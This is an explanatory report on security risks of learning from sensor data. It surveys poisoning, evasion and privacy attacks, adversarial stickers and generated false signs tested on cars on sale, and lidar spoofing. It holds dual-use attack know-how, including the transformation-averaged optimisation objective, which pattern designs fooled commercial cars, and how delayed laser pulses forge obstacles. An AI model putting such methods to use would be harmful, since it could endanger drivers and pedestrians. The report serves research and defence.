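# Security risks of learning from sensor data in automated vehicles, medical devices and other emerging technologies

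## How machines learn from sensor data and where attackers can interfere

Many machines act on what their sensors measure. A car brakes when its cameras and radar detect an obstacle, an insulin pump adjusts a dose when a sensor under the skin detects rising glucose, and a factory controller raises an alarm when a motor vibrates unusually. A growing number of these machines use a learned model to turn measurements into actions. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to example data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Engineers use such models for tasks where nobody can write good rules, such as recognising a pedestrian from the pixel values in a picture.

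Learned models open these machines to attacks that ordinary software does not face. An attacker can alter what the sensor measures, corrupt the examples the model learns from, or extract information about the people whose data trained it. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, traces it to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective method for fooling neural networks, the layered models used in most current image recognition. Early attacks mostly targeted files and e-mails. When a model's input comes from a sensor, an attacker can use paint, sound or laser light, and the attack can cause a collision.

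In this report, the sensor stream is the ongoing flow of measurements that a system receives from the world. Training fits a model to examples, and inference applies the model to new inputs. The attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can influence a system or get information out of it.

### From measurement to action

When a camera behind a car's windscreen faces a stop sign, light from the sign falls on the camera's chip, which turns it into a weak electrical signal. Circuits amplify the signal, filter out noise and convert it into numbers, and an interface sends the numbers to the car's computer. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of security research by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), describes the same main parts, plus a power supply, in most modern sensors. An attacker can already interfere at several points in this process. Anyone can tamper with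 the sign. The chip and its circuits respond to some signals they were not designed to receive. Someone with access to the device or its connections can replace the numbers after measurement, which is called false data injection.

The numbers then enter the learned model. In an interview with Nathans, *How artificial intelligence can be turned against us*, Arjun Bhagoji of a Princeton research group described two common designs. One draws a box around each object in the picture and labels it, for example as "pedestrian" or "road sign". The other divides the whole picture into regions and labels each one, including the background. Both designs pass their labels to a separate control module, which determines whether to stop or drive on. If the model labels a pedestrian as background, that label won't cause the control module to brake.

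A vehicle goes through several steps between labelling an object and braking. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones and found a common sequence. Perception identifies objects and localisation estimates the vehicle's own position. Self-driving cars add tracking, which follows each object from frame to frame, and prediction, which extrapolates its motion. Planning then chooses a path and control carries it out. The vehicle's actions change what its sensors measure next, which makes the process a closed loop. The loop can be very fast. In PX4, a widely used flight-control program, the low-level controllers that keep a drone stable run about 400 times a second.

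Fooling one component does not guarantee harm to the whole system, as Zhang and colleagues stress, because later steps in the chain may remove the error. They grade each injected error by properties such as how precisely the attacker controls it and how steadily it persists, then assess which later steps it can pass. An error that appears in fewer than 90% of frames is too intermittent to disrupt prediction directly. But tracking is designed to bridge short gaps, so it can turn an intermittent phantom object into a steady one. Prediction can then extend the phantom's path until it crosses the car's own, causing the planner to brake hard. Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate, can stop the same error early if the unaffected sensors outweigh the compromised one. The analysis assumes separate modules and excludes end-to-end driving, in which one network turns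 sensor data into driving commands, so the findings about where errors stop may not hold there.

Errors can pass through the whole chain even without an attacker. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's perception system switched between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and the car began to brake too late.

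### From stored measurements back into training

The manufacturer may also store the picture of the stop sign, have people label it, and add it to the examples used to train the next version of the model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that its answers agree more closely with the labels. The manufacturer then sends the new version to the devices, where it processes the pictures they take from then on.

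An attacker can interfere with each of these steps. NIST lists the training data, the labels, the model's weights and the learning algorithm's code as things an attacker might partly control. Many developers also start from a model trained by another organisation, which gives attackers more opportunities to interfere. Some systems use federated learning, in which each device, such as a phone or vehicle, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which merges them. The server never receives the raw data, which protects the owner's privacy but makes it harder to inspect contributions for tampering.

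Not every system is open to every attack. Herpig's *Attack Surface of Machine Learning* describes a model that learns only after deployment, and so has no training set in the developer's laboratory for attackers to poison. By the same reasoning, if a device's model stays fixed after it leaves the factory, later users cannot corrupt the model through their own measurements, though they can still feed it misleading inputs.

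### How this differs from attacking ordinary software

An attack on ordinary software usually exploits a programming error or a stolen credential. The CERT Coordination Center, which studies software vulnerabilities at Carnegie Mellon University, collected many examples from connected devices in the mid-2010s. The *2016 Emerging Technology Domains Risk Survey* (King, Klinedinst and colleagues, 2016) describes how researchers took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee through its dashboard electronics in 2015, which led to the first vehicle recall over cybersecurity. The survey also cites a review of ten popular household devices, in which 70% used unencrypted network services and 60% used unencrypted updates. An engineer can locate each of these flaws in the code or configuration and, at least in principle, correct it.

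Learned models run on the same computers as other software and inherit the same flaws. Herpig notes that most conventional attacks work against them too. An attacker who has the password to a hospital's server doesn't need adversarial machine learning. Training adds further weaknesses that remain even when the code is correct and the passwords are safe.

A correctly formatted input can produce a wrong output without any bug in the program. For example, a photograph of a stop sign with a few stickers on it may have the right size and file format, and every line of the program may run as its author intended, but the program can still mislabel the sign. A filter that rejects malformed inputs would let this photograph through.

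Training data, like code, also helps determine how a program behaves. Because training draws general patterns from particular examples, false examples can change a model's answers to inputs that the attacker never touched, whereas a false record in an ordinary database gives a false answer about that record. Someone with no access to the program can therefore alter its behaviour, and a reviewer who reads the source code will find no trace of the change.

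A trained model may retain traces of its data. Its weights are computed from the training examples, and its answers sometimes differ measurably between examples it was trained on and examples it was not. According to NIST, an outsider can learn about the data from the finished model's answers even if encryption kept the data secret throughout training. A company that guards its patient records well can therefore still expose them by publishing a model.

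### Poisoning, evasion, privacy attacks and the deceived sensor

Princeton University's *Protecting smart machines from smart attacks*, a 2019 account of work by the engineer Prateek Mittal's group, sorts attacks on learning systems into three classes. One is poisoning, which corrupts what the model learns. In its example, a navigation service learns about congestion from drivers' phones, and an attacker who sends false reports can distort the routes it recommends to everyone. In a variant called model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the updates that participants send in shared training. The Princeton group demonstrated this on a model that sorted pictures of footwear.

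In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input at inference so that a model that learned from genuine data and otherwise performs well gives the wrong output. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The Princeton group's examples were restaurant signs with small added marks, which a road-sign model classified as stop signs.

Privacy attacks try to extract information without changing the machine's behaviour. In membership inference, the attacker uses a model's answers to work out whether a given person's data was used to train it. If a hospital trained the model on its patients' data, a positive result suggests that the person was once a patient there. The Princeton group found that some defences against evasion make models more vulnerable to membership inference.

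NIST sorts attacks by what they damage as well as by when they happen. For example, an attacker may use poisoning either to ruin a model's overall accuracy, which its owner is likely to notice, or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. To use a backdoor, the attacker must place the trigger among the training examples and later show it to the working system. Attackers can also target availability, for example with inputs that make a model use far more time or energy than normal.

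The three Princeton classes concern the model, but sensor data also has a physical layer, where an attacker can deceive the sensor itself. Xiao and colleagues observe that every sensor converts a physical quantity into a number in an intended way, but also in some unintended ways. A microphone should record audible sound, from 20 hertz to 20 kilohertz. Many microphones also respond to ultrasound above that range, and imperfections in the circuits can convert it into an audible-range signal. An attacker can use this to insert a spoken command into the recording that nobody in the room heard. Xiao and colleagues call this an out-of-range weakness because the signal is of the right physical kind but outside the intended limits.

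In a cross-field weakness, a sensor responds to a kind of signal it was not designed to measure. A flickering laser beam can warm part of a microphone and make it move slightly, and the microphone converts that movement into a signal as if it were sound. Motion sensors contain small vibrating structures, so sound at their natural frequency can register as movement. Attackers can also exploit the conversion of a signal into numbers. A converter that takes 1,000 readings a second gets the same readings from a vibration of 1,010 hertz as from one of 10 hertz, so a fast signal can be recorded as a slow one unless a filter removes it first.

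Spoofing means sending a sensor a forged signal that it registers as real. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots, drones and vehicles, contrasts it with jamming, which drowns out or blocks the true signal. Jamming makes a sensor useless, which a system can often notice, whereas a good forgery looks like an ordinary reading. Xiao and colleagues add a third aim, snooping, in which the attacker picks up faint signals that a sensor gives off, for example to recover what someone types on a touchscreen.

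A sticker on a road sign and a laser aimed at a sensor may cause the same accident, but they exploit different faults. The camera measures the scene with the sticker correctly and the model misinterprets it, whereas the laser makes the measurement itself false, even though the model may interpret it correctly. A better model could therefore help with the sticker but do little about the laser. Research on vehicles covers both kinds of attack. *SoK* (2026) surveys 20 ways to attack vehicle perception and sorts them by medium into printed patches, solid objects and devices that send false signals. Attackers can also combine the two kinds by using a forged signal to deliver an adversarial example.

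### What the attacker knows and can reach

An attack's success rate means little without the conditions under which researchers measured it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its structure and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST places a range of gray-box attacks between these two, such as those in which the attacker knows the model's structure but not its weights. White-box attacks are mainly useful for testing a system against the worst case. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the access that any user has.

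Keeping a model secret gives limited protection, because adversarial examples designed for one model often work on others. In a transfer attack, the attacker designs the input on their own model and uses it against another whose internals they do not know. This can work because models trained by different teams for the same task tend to make some of the same mistakes.

An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their access to it. NIST distinguishes between control over the training data, the labels, the model, the source code and the inputs at inference, and the ability to query the model. A passer-by with a sticker controls only one input. A participant in federated learning controls a small part of the training and may never see the inputs that other people's devices receive.

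These distinctions are less clear for products that anyone can buy. Xiao and colleagues found that most studies of sensor attacks assume the attacker cannot touch the victim's device but has examined an identical one beforehand, and can tell from outside whether the attack worked, for instance by watching how the machine behaves. This assumption is realistic for a car or a phone, because there may be a million copies with the same sensors and the same model, but less realistic for a control system built for a single plant.

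### Why small changes can matter

It may seem odd that a change too small to notice can reverse a model's output. The simplest kind of learned model shows how this can happen. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the inputs are the brightness values of 10,000 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. Every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the model reports a stop sign when the score s is above zero. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture, darkening pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 2.0. A picture that scored 1.0 now scores −1.0. If the model converts scores into probabilities in the usual way, the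 estimated probability of a stop sign falls from 73% to 27%.

Random pixel changes of the same size barely affect the score, because about half raise it, half lower it, and most of the effect cancels. The typical net change grows with the square root of the number of pixels, and here it is √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02. The directed change shifts the score a hundred times as much, although it alters each pixel by the same amount. A model can therefore pass every test with random sensor noise and still be easy to fool with directed changes.

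Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument in general form. If each of n inputs moves by ε and the weights have average size m, the score can move by ε × m × n, so the danger grows with the number of inputs. They tested a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they moved every pixel by a quarter of the full brightness range. People can see this change but still read the digits easily. Fawzi and Fawzi (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that for linear models the gap between random and worst-case changes grows in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs, which agrees with the factor of 100 in the example.

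Deep networks, the many-layered neural networks that most of these machines use, are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same reasoning to apply. As evidence, they used a method that computes, for each pixel, which direction of change increases the network's error, and then changes every pixel by a small amount in that direction. One deep network misclassified 89.4% of the digits altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

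The linear explanation fails when taken literally, however. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces joined together, and if the explanation held as stated, a picture and its altered version would lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a method for computing exactly where a straight line through the space of possible pictures crosses from one piece to the next. In the paper's tests, the line between a picture and its altered version crossed many pieces, more than a line in a random direction did. The slopes along this line differed from the slope at the starting picture by more than 250% on average.

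*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that the square-root gap also holds for nonlinear models, provided that the boundary between two classes is nearly flat close to the input, even if it curves sharply elsewhere. The paper also shows that an attacker who can make changes in only m randomly chosen directions out of d needs a change about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest one that would work with all directions available. With 10,000 inputs and 100 available directions, that is a factor of ten. The formula is only a rough guide to physical attacks, because a sticker covers a particular patch of pixels rather than a random selection of directions, but it suggests why an attacker with partial control may succeed by making a larger change.

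Researchers have not settled why deep networks have such nearby boundaries. An influential account from 2019 holds that models rely on patterns that predict the right answer in ordinary data but do not survive small changes to the input. More recent work focuses on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, so a change aimed at one feature disturbs others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents evidence that superposition is at least one cause. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to make a model vulnerable but is not required. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts: when training includes adversarial examples, the network drops the fragile patterns and needs less overlap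 because it has fewer features to store. The paper still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question.

### Where such systems are in use

Security specialists began to see these risks as urgent rather suddenly. For the 2016 CERT survey, King and colleagues scored new technologies from 0 to 4 on the harm that a security incident could do to safety, privacy, finances and operations. Machine learning scored 0, 0, 0 and 2, below the total of 4 needed for a closer look. A year later, *2017 Emerging Technology Domains Risk Survey* (Klinedinst, Land and O'Meara, 2017) gave it 3, 3, 4 and 2 and made it one of three high priorities, alongside intelligent transport and smart robots. Both surveys used the same 2015 list of technologies, so the higher scores probably reflect a change in judgment more than a change in the products. Klinedinst and colleagues singled out learning sensors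 that guide physical actions, as in self-driving vehicles, but knew of no attack on machine learning outside research at the time. By 2025, NIST reported that such attacks had been demonstrated under real-world conditions, though this does not by itself mean that criminals had used them.

Deployment is uneven. The National Academies call machine learning indispensable to the car industry, where it supports collision warning and lane keeping in cars that still need an attentive driver. In 2025, Mercedes offered a system in California and Nevada that drives itself under certain conditions. Factory robots commonly use learned models for sensing and positioning, but general-purpose robots remain rare in production. In surgery, models mostly handle single parts of an operation, such as identifying organs or tracking instruments, with an expert in charge. The table below lists typical uses, some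 still at an early stage.

| Domain | Typical sensors | What the model learns | What the output controls | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | Cameras, radar, laser ranging (lidar), satellite positioning | Objects, signs, lanes, the likely motion of others | Warnings, braking, steering | National Academies; Zhang and colleagues |
| Drones and robots | Motion sensors, cameras, lidar, satellite positioning | Obstacles, the machine's own position | Route, speed, movements | Zhang and colleagues; *Safety in Embodied AI* |
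| Medical devices | MRI and ultrasound scanners, wearable monitors, surgical cameras | Signs of disease, anatomy, instruments in view | Diagnoses, steps in robot-assisted surgery | National Academies |
| Industry | Meters and sensors on machinery and power grids, cameras | Faults, product quality, future demand | Alarms, maintenance, power distribution, robot arms | National Academies |
| Phones and the connected home | Cameras, microphones, location and motion sensors | The owner's face, traffic conditions, when people are at home | Unlocking, route advice, heating | Nathans; Princeton University; King and colleagues |

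## Altered road signs and lane markings in cars on sale

Many new cars read road signs through a camera behind the windscreen. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 offered this feature. The car shows the sign on its dashboard, and some cars, such as Tesla's, also react to it automatically. An attacker might try to hide a real sign from the car or make it register one that does not exist. Researchers have done both to their own recognition models since the late 2010s. On cars on sale, false signs have worked far more often than attempts to hide real ones, which have mostly failed.

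### How a printed pattern keeps working from many distances and angles

An altered picture that fools a model on a computer usually stops working on a road. As a car approaches a sign, the sign grows and tilts in the camera's picture, and the light on it changes. Printers also get colours slightly wrong, and cameras add noise. In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) altered 1,000 pictures of traffic signs using a standard method that fits each alteration to a single fixed picture. Random changes to angle, brightness and size then made 89.75% of the attacks fail.

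Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation, which designs a pattern for many views at once. The attacker first chooses the range of conditions that the pattern must survive, such as rotation, changes of size, dim or bright light, camera noise and printing errors. A computer then searches for the altered picture x′ that maximises

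E[ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the altered picture, and t is a transformation drawn at random from the chosen range, so t(x′) is the altered picture as a camera might record it. P is the probability the model assigns to the label the attacker wants. The distance d measures how different the altered and original pictures look after the same transformation, and λ sets the size of the penalty for that difference. E is the average over all the transformations.

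Because the formula averages logarithms, it heavily penalises a pattern that fails from even one angle. Suppose there are only two views. One pattern has a probability of getting the target label of 99% from the front and 1% from the side, which gives an average logarithm of −2.3. The other has a probability of 80% from both, which gives −0.2. The search therefore selects the second pattern, although it is weaker from the front.

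Because no computer can try every possible view, the program draws a batch of views at random, works out how changing each pixel would affect the average score, adjusts the picture and draws again. Athalye and colleagues made 1,000 altered pictures this way and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the model gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern. A standard image model labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints and a turtle in two. A baseball designed to be labelled an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100 photographs. When Sitawarin and colleagues used the same kind of averaging on traffic signs, random transformations made 3.6% of the attacks fail.

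Athalye and colleagues found that an alteration generally has to be larger to work from a wider range of views, which makes it easier to see. A camera must also detect the alteration from a distance, so attacks on road signs tend to use visible patches or posters rather than faint noise. The usual method of finding an alteration requires access to the model's internals, to compute the effect of each pixel. If a car's software is secret, the attacker has to rely on a transfer attack, which is designed on a substitute model called a surrogate.

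### Early demonstrations

The best-known demonstration used a stop sign with a few black and white stickers. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, shaped the stickers to resemble graffiti, which people expect on signs and tend to ignore. They designed the stickers to work across photographs of real signs as well as simulated views, because simulations can miss physical effects. Their recognition model classified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit from all 15 stationary test positions and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a moving car.

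The test did not use the car's own systems. The researchers filmed with a smartphone at up to 20 mph and cut the sign out of each picture by hand before giving it to a model they had trained. When a program cropped the pictures less exactly, the model labelled the stickered sign as a speed limit only 70% of the time on average. A real car must also find the sign in the whole picture before it can label it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) made this objection in its title. By the end of that year, the researchers who ran the sticker test had extended their method to one such detector.

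*Rogue Signs*, the source of the altered restaurant signs that Princeton University publicised in 2019, showed that an attacker need not touch a traffic sign. A model trained only on traffic signs gives a traffic-sign label to any picture it receives. An ordinary round logo normally gets a low-confidence label that changes from frame to frame, so the system can discard it as a mistake, whereas an optimised logo keeps one high-confidence label across frames.

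Sitawarin and colleagues stuck 30-inch posters on a pole and drove past at about 10 mph with a camera behind the windscreen. Their recogniser gave the attacker's label in 95.24% of the detected frames for signs designed from a blank disc, but in only 56.60% for altered logos. The paper's summary reports success above 95%, which holds only for the blank-disc designs. The full study, *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018), added lenticular prints, which show different pictures from different angles, so a driver and a camera mounted elsewhere in the car could see two different signs.

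Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on a car already on sale. The team first tried to make a Tesla lose track of a real lane line, but succeeded only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. The team concluded that the lane recognition was robust, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

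Tencent Keen Security Lab then tested the opposite case, whether a system that recognises damaged lines would also accept a few marks that merely suggest a line. The team put small stickers on the ground at an intersection and switched on Autosteer, Tesla's lane-keeping function. The car treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane marking and steered into the oncoming lane.

Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern, because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so. Tesla also said, about the team's research as a whole, that it had "never seen a single customer ever affected". The first answer depends on an attentive driver, so it would not apply to a car that drives without one.

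False signs soon fooled other commercial equipment. *bAdvertisement* (2022) reports an attack on the Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance camera. The researchers changed one number in a lottery advertisement from 35 to 30 so that the device would take it for a 30 km/h speed limit. The number already looked much like a speed sign, so they needed no elaborate pattern. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) describes how Morgulis and colleagues extended the Princeton method to speed limits and tested full-size prints in a black-box drive-by experiment.

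### Hiding signs from four cars on sale

Before 2024, there was little evidence from cars on sale. Wang and colleagues found six published methods that had hidden or faked signs in physical tests with patches or posters. Only two had been tested on a commercial vehicle, and each on just one. Wang and colleagues therefore borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they listed five models without saying which four they had used: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

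One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, which gave the researchers five functions to attack. They tried to hide the signs with three published methods, including a later version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, and designed each method's patterns on two surrogate models. This made 30 combinations, all black-box transfer attacks. Nobody had released code for the methods, so the researchers rebuilt them. On research models, the rebuilt versions hid signs in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of cases, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers.

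The researchers ran the tests on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. For each combination, they drove the car past the altered sign three times at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. Without stickers, the cars showed every sign in every run.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the stickers had no effect in any of the three runs. In the other two, they hid a stop sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for transfer attacks. Both successes involved the same function on the same car. No attack worked on that car's speed-limit function.

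The original results poorly predicted which methods would work on these cars. Eykholt and colleagues' method produced one of the two successes, although it had transferred in only 18.9% of cases in the original tests. The method with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although its original paper reported success against a commercial vehicle.

Three runs cannot show that a particular combination never works. An attack that hides a sign one time in five would fail in all three runs about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). The overall result is more reliable because it rests on 90 runs. Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all sales of the five candidate brands, including the one they did not test, and assumes that one model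 represents each brand.

### Why storing a sign makes it harder to hide

Wang and colleagues propose that a major reason for the low success rate is that some cars store a sign and its position until they have passed it, a design the researchers call spatial memorisation. They held a sign in front of a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited between 20 and 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars responded in every run as if the sign were still there, whereas ordinary object tracking usually keeps a lost object for no more than three seconds.

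If such a car detects a real sign even once on the approach, it will display the sign. A hiding attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a false sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose there are m such moments and the attack works at each one with probability p, independently of the others. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = pᵐ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

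If a sign stays in view for two seconds and a system needs a tenth of a second to store it, there are 20 moments at which an attack can work or fail. An attack that works 90% of the time at each moment hides the sign in all 20 with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment creates a false sign at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

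In practice, the moments are not independent. Stickers that work in one frame will probably work in the next, because the camera has barely moved. The more similar the moments are, the closer the two results come to the single-moment figures of 90% and 10%.

A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four seconds at 30 mph. The slow tests on the car park roof therefore gave the cars many more chances to detect each sign than normal driving would, so hiding attacks might succeed somewhat more often on a real road.

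Wang and colleagues measured how often the printed attacks fooled research models at different distances, then calculated how often they would succeed against a car that stores the signs it detects and travels at 25 to 35 mph. Even in the white-box setting, Eykholt and colleagues' method, which worked in an average of 56.8% of frames, would succeed in only 6.6% of approaches. It hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, which would give the car ample opportunity to detect it. Another method can either hide a stop sign or create one, and its transfer attacks had calculated success rates of 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for creating.

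Memory does not explain all of the results, because the one car that did not store signs also resisted every attack, and both successful attacks were on a car that did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vulnerable stop-sign function may have been tuned to avoid false alarms or may rely on an older model, but they could not inspect the software to check. In full self-driving software, too, fooling a model does not always fool the vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time could still fail to affect the vehicle once tracking, planning and control were involved.

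### False signs from image generators

If storing detected signs in memory helps false-sign attacks, they should succeed more often on real cars than attacks that hide signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that false signs succeeded in 97% of runs on two cars from leading brands. Two members of the team had also worked on the four-car study. As in that study, the team moved the car away between runs so that a stored sign would not be counted twice.

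The DiffSign method uses a text-to-image model, which draws a picture from a written description. The attacker describes an object that resembles a traffic sign but lacks the features that people rely on most to recognize it. For example, a ghost might replace the word "STOP". The program then adjusts the picture to increase both a sign detector's confidence that it has found the chosen sign and the picture's similarity to the description. Matching the description keeps the missing word from reappearing. As in expectation over transformation, the program also varies the viewing angle and places the picture against real backgrounds.

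The method exploits a difference between how people and models recognise signs. When Ma and colleagues removed the word from generated pictures of stop signs, people recognised only 19% of them, but a model still recognised 82%. When they changed the shape instead, the model recognised only 62%. People seem to depend mainly on the text, and models more on shape and colour.

For the outdoor tests, the researchers printed posters 60 centimetres across and filmed them from up to 30 metres away in sun, cloud and darkness. A research detector reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames overall, but in only 47.8% of frames for the stop sign at night. The researchers also drove the two commercial cars past posters placed in front of the car or to one side, ten times for each arrangement. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard or central screen showed a 5 km/h limit or a warning about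 children crossing.

A car may display a sign on its dashboard without braking for it. Ma and colleagues studied braking in a simulator, where a false stop sign caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs. Earlier attack methods caused no unnecessary stops because the simulated car detected their signs too late to respond. The rates of 97% for false signs and 6.67% for hidden ones are consistent with the explanation based on memory, but the two studies used different cars, signs and attack methods, so the comparison cannot show that memory caused the difference.

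The disguise was only partly convincing. Of 121 participants, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. Only 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life, although this was more than twice the figure for each of three earlier methods.

None of the defences that Ma and colleagues tested stopped every attack. One program that searches for suspicious patches cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the system then detected only 4% of genuine signs. Another preserved 97% of genuine detections but still let the attack succeed 83% of the time. A different kind of program, ContraNet, looks for a mismatch between what a picture appears to show and the features the model relies on. It detected the false signs without text but missed those with text. Ma and colleagues consider this approach promising.

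Other recent attacks are designed to be harder for people to notice. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) confines the alteration to a sign's edge. In tests on research models using photographs of A4 prints, the attack's success fell with distance. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) uses light just outside the visible range. The hardest case was getting a model to misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, probably because the two look so different.

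*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys several more attacks. One uses flickering lights to create stripes that appear in the camera's image but are invisible to people. Another uses reflective patches that have no effect until a car's headlights hit them at night. On the road surface, patterns that look like dirt can make a lane-centring system steer to one side, and posters that look like part of the road can make a detector report objects that are not there.

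### Why not simply remove the sign?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raises a basic objection to this line of work. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some intersections lack signs they should have, so designers of self-driving cars must prepare for missing signs anyway.

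The four-car study strengthens this objection for attacks that hide signs. Specialists rebuilt three of the most promising published methods and hid signs from the cars in 6.67% of runs, whereas covering the sign with a bag would have worked every time.

The usual argument for disguising an attack on a road sign is that it lasts longer. Drivers can see that a sign has fallen and may report it, whereas stickers that resemble graffiti may stay up for weeks. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* accepts that a subtle attack may be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. The paper looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an alteration that people could not see, but found no compelling example. Most attackers could use a cruder method if the subtle one failed.

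Attacks that make a car detect a nonexistent sign are harder to dismiss, because an attacker cannot get the same result by removing a real sign. Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker could print a pattern on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle and have the car mistake it for a sign, without touching any official sign. They also argue that the pattern breaks no traffic rule because it does not look like a sign to people, but that would hardly protect someone who displayed it to cause a crash.

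An attacker can also create a false sign simply by putting up a copy of a real one. Shops sell T-shirts with speed-limit signs on them. Unlike a copy, the optimised pattern does not look like a traffic sign to most people. This helps an attacker who wants the pattern to stay in place, or wants drivers not to understand why their cars slowed down. It matters much less to someone who needs only a few minutes on one road.

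A car could reject many false speed limits, whether copied or disguised, by comparing the camera's reading with a map. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of such checks in the websites and manuals of the 13 brands that offer sign recognition. They found no mention of any source other than the camera for 12 of the brands.

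## False laser echoes and the protection that other sensors give

The cars in the stop-sign tests appeared to read signs using only a camera. To detect obstacles, Tesla also relies on cameras alone, while Waymo and most other manufacturers of self-driving cars combine several types of sensor, as Weißenberg (2026) reports in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*. These often include lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and works in the dark. Researchers have forged and erased the measurements of commercial lidars, in some tests from the side of a road. The danger this poses to a car depends largely on its other sensors.

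### How a pulse becomes a distance

A lidar sends out a short pulse of infrared light and times the echo:

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the light travels to the object and back. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so the sensor records a delay of 100 nanoseconds as a distance of 15 metres. It repeats the measurement in many directions, typically completing 10 to 20 scans a second. Each scan produces a point cloud, the set of positions from which light appeared to return.

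The receiver cannot identify the source of a pulse. If an attacker's pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the sensor fires, the sensor records a point 15 metres away, even if the road is empty. A pulse that arrives 10 nanoseconds later puts the point 1.5 metres farther out.

In the simplest forgery, the attacker records the sensor's laser pulse and sends it back. The attacker can send the copy only after the pulse arrives, so the false object always appears farther away than the attacker. To place it closer, the attacker must predict when the sensor will fire in a given direction. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) calls this a synchronised attack.

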